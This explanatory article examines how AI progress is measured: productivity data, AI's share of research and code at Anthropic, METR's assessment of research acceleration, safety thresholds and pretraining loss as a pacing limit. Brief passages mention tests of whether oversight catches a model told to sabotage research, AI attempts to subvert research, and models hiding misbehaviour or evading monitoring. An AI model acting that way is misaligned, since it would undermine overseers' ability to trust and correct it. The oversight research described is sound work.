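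On this view, better models do little to speed up the later stages. The technology publisher O'Reilly compares the argument to the history of electricity, cars and the internet, where economic, social and infrastructure constraints slowed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the effects to be small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that cars and social media had social effects nobody foresaw.

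Their critics can reply that effects may lag behind capability and then arrive quickly. In the GDPval calculation, the time saved rises from 11% with GPT-5 to more than half with a model that wins 80% of comparisons. Many firms that would not reorganise their work to save 11% of the time would do so to save half, so steady improvement in models could lead to a sudden rise in adoption. AI also reaches customers over an internet connection they already have, whereas factories had to install new machinery to use electricity.

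Revenue is the best evidence for the critics. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would grow less than fivefold in a year, but its revenue run rate later jumped, so the question is still open.

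The productivity figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since annual growth has stayed close to its long-run average through two years of rapid progress in AI. But the critics also expect a lag, so steady growth in 2026 is consistent with both views. A few years of growth near 4 or 5% would favour the critics, provided other causes could not explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case if productivity growth stayed near 2% while AI sales kept multiplying.

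### Why scores can rise while statistics stay flat

The benchmark scores and the productivity statistics can both be accurate. A model can improve in a day, while a company may need months to choose a product, train its staff and change its procedures. The hours people spend on this count as work immediately, but the benefits come later, so measured productivity can fall at first.

Some benefits of AI don't appear in output statistics. If a lawyer uses AI to write a better contract for the same fee, measured output may not change. It also doesn't rise when someone gets good advice from a free chatbot. The Riemann proof was one of the great achievements of the year but added almost nothing to measured output.

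AI can also shift work rather than reduce it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them. Prospect reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Perhaps faster reading of scans led doctors to order more of them, or left radiologists more time for other duties. The clinic might also have hired even more radiologists without AI. The figures don't establish whether any of these explanations is right, but they show that a hospital can automate many tasks in a profession and still employ more of its members.

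Finally, the parts of a job that AI does not speed up limit how much time it saves overall. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a product, a model that codes instantly shortens the whole process by at most 30%. Mathematics now has a similar bottleneck. Volunteers verified the Riemann proof in about a day, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

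## Measuring AI development inside companies

The companies that build AI also use it heavily, and if it speeds up their research, future models will arrive sooner. A benchmark can suggest that a model is able to help with that research, but measuring how much of the research it does requires records from inside the companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 kinds of record for companies to keep.

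AI research can be described as a cycle in which people choose ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. Designing experiments involves a lot of coding, and most of the benchmarks cover this stage. Besides SWE-bench, they include MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning contests, and PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published papers from scratch. Choosing ideas is almost untested, although in one early experiment AI could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is also little data on how well AI can monitor a large training run, where engineers often rely on rules of thumb and step in as problems arise.

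### Fourteen things to record

| Type of record | What companies would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Models' performance on research tasks; how AI, people and mixed teams compare on them; whether oversight systems catch a model told to sabotage research; signs of misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
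| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most direct evidence of automation. If researchers stopped writing code and spent their days instructing agents and reviewing the results, time-tracking software would show it, regardless of the agents' benchmark scores. Computing power is another clue, because a company that hands more research to AI will use more of its computing power to run models for its own staff. Comparing this with the computing power it uses to serve customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth.

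Computing's share of research spending, which economists would call the capital share, is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on salaries and everything else, a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 82%, although AI is doing no more of the work. The number of researchers is also hard to interpret, because it might fall as AI takes over their work, or rise because each person still needed for what AI can't do has become more valuable.

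Several of the records concern oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by helping people check code, or widen it by producing more code than anyone can read. A company that found AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work increased would have reason to worry, even if neither trend was alarming alone. Companies could also ask their safety teams and the teams that train new models the same survey questions. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

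Most of these records show automation only after it has happened, and they could mislead about what comes next. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, the records would show very high automation while progress still depended on a few people. Automating that last step might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. The companies would also collect most of the data themselves, so outsiders would need a way to check it. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

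### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from several tests that go beyond coding benchmarks, although the results are strongest where someone has already set the goal. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

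Another experiment asked agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells.

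Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real working sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% result does not show that the model has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between models is also uncertain. If the two results came from separate samples of 129, the 95% interval around the 13-point difference would run from about 1 to 25 points.

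In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic examined the work itself instead of test scores. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate another model's contribution or miss a decision that a researcher made in conversation and never wrote down. Such biases could easily make the 26% figure wrong, but they are less likely to account for the whole rise, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

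The rise may still look more sudden than the actual change in the work. Claude could have done a little more of each project every month, but a project would count only once Claude went from helping to leading it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The published endpoints are consistent with a wide range of forecasts. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% the following February, while a steady rise in log-odds reaches 92%.

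### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

The most widely quoted figures are about code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share passed 90% in September, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether engineers are working faster. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of them and she writes 20, Claude's share is 80% and total output hasn't changed. If together they produce 800 lines a day, of which she writes 160, Claude's share is still 80% but total output is eight times as large.

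Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times, according to the October filing. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and it would be very surprising if useful work had grown as fast.

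Arithmetic gives another reason for doubt. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result, and that every finished piece of work needs both in fixed proportion. If AI makes the coding instant, she can finish at most twice as much work, and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that something else has changed. Perhaps AI has also sped up her other work, the new code is longer than it needs to be, or much of it goes into projects that get less thought.

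Kwa uses the eightfold figure to estimate that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, but he lists ways he could be wrong. AI's code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. In a hypothetical case, researchers produce eight times as many lines, but each task takes twice as many lines, so they produce four times as much working software. If ordinary work makes up 1.5 times the original output and low-stakes extras worth a tenth as much make up the other 2.5, the total value is 1.75 times what it was.

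Work that would not have been done without AI can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes are a real benefit but should not be counted as four years of saved labour.

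In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should have excluded projects taken on only because AI was available. Anthropic still thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial had already shown that programmers can believe AI makes them faster when it slows them down. METR (2026) had also judged an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, to be weak evidence. It criticised the small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, mostly because of other evidence.

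Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would overstate how much faster research goes, because experiments also need computing power, and the number of chips does not grow when researchers get more done. Kwa guesses that research as a whole will go twice as fast only when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. Reviewing code also takes time, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change first. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that the check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

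### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders have closely examined only once whether all this makes Anthropic's models improve faster, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits.

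METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, covering only well-specified tasks.

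The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes models the company has not released. METR estimated that since October 2025 AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. He writes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that scores jumped once when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace.

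The 95% interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the estimate based only on Anthropic's models could be more accurate.

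AECI also shares the weaknesses of other benchmark indexes. Equal increases in its score may not reflect equal gains in ability, and its tests mostly have clear right answers. METR's evidence from inside the company therefore can't show whether models are improving as quickly at choosing what to research, where they were weaker in its own tests of judgment.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If it applies to the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it to 1.9 times, an increase of about 60%. That is compatible with the much larger gains researchers report for themselves, because limited computing power slows research and self-reports tend to be too high. However, there is no comparison case in which Anthropic did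 the same research without Claude. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, but it thinks other causes besides AI contributed in late 2025, and the size of their contribution remains a matter of judgment.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That commercial reason is believable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers also can't check METR's finding, which Lorica repeats, that no obvious bottleneck would stop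 further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

One reason to take the result seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing private data have probably seen persuasive evidence, although outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence was.

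### A threshold met on expectation

These estimates matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (quoted by Chan and colleagues). The threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed such a speed-up or only expects it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect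 from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. If both speedups were exact and on the same scale, Anthropic's recent pace would be about 3.6 times that of the two years before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9), well above a doubling. But the first speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and there is little reason to think AI doing research caused it. A threshold meant to detect automation therefore needs more than a growth rate, which can't distinguish speedups caused by automation from those with other causes.

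Relying on expectations lets a company strengthen its safeguards before the acceleration arrives. Chan and colleagues' warning that most records lag behind events supports this approach. But outsiders can do little to check a company's expectations about models it has not yet built, whereas they can check an observation, at least in principle. If METR is right about July, Anthropic also made its statement months after its current models had given it grounds to do so.

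### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

Benchmarks and indexes rely on tasks that become less useful over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies instead track how well their models predict text. Language models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and act as assistants.

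At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss, which is lower for better models, is the average over all the tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability equally over four tokens each time, including the right one.

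A company can measure loss without an answer key or a judge, using text it has kept out of training. Loss also changes smoothly, without the long flat stretches in scores on a benchmark that is too hard or too easy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of data from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, these rates mean that the typical probability the models gave the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

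Like the 1.9 from AECI, the seven is a ratio of two slopes on one particular scale. It does not mean OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. The new trend covers less than a year, and a larger training run or better data could lower the loss without researchers working any faster. A model trained on more code would also do better on this data without improving as much on other text.

#### Kaplan's reply

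Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the models he used as examples.

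| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, though their losses are nearly the same. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which is more than a year's progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, yet it scores 12 points lower on AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models but ranks third of the four OpenAI models on AECI.

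Kaplan's examples show that loss misses something important, but the index they rely on may exaggerate how much, because benchmarks favour the checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 may have been better than its score of 137 suggests at things the index doesn't test. Determining which measure is closer to the truth would take evidence from outside both, such as judgments of real work.

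#### From a measure to a limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to control the pace of development. Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He acknowledges four difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, they are only distantly related to tests that anyone could act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Loss has a minimum because some text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model predicting coin tosses could not get its loss below 0.69. Near such a minimum, a tiny fall in loss might mean a large gain in ability.

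Developers usually try to look good on a benchmark, but a limit on loss would also give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss could stay high enough to comply with the limit however capable it was. They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks limiting loss is much better than limiting computing power alone, since much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

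Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. According to oaoage, he would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage also reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Shared figures would still need careful interpretation, because each company measures loss with its own code, and only the slopes of their curves can be compared.

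The speed-up of research would be the hardest of these to share, because it depends on the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could show their most sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials, or that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Either would protect trade secrets better than publishing each company's figures, but the public would have to trust whoever had seen the data.
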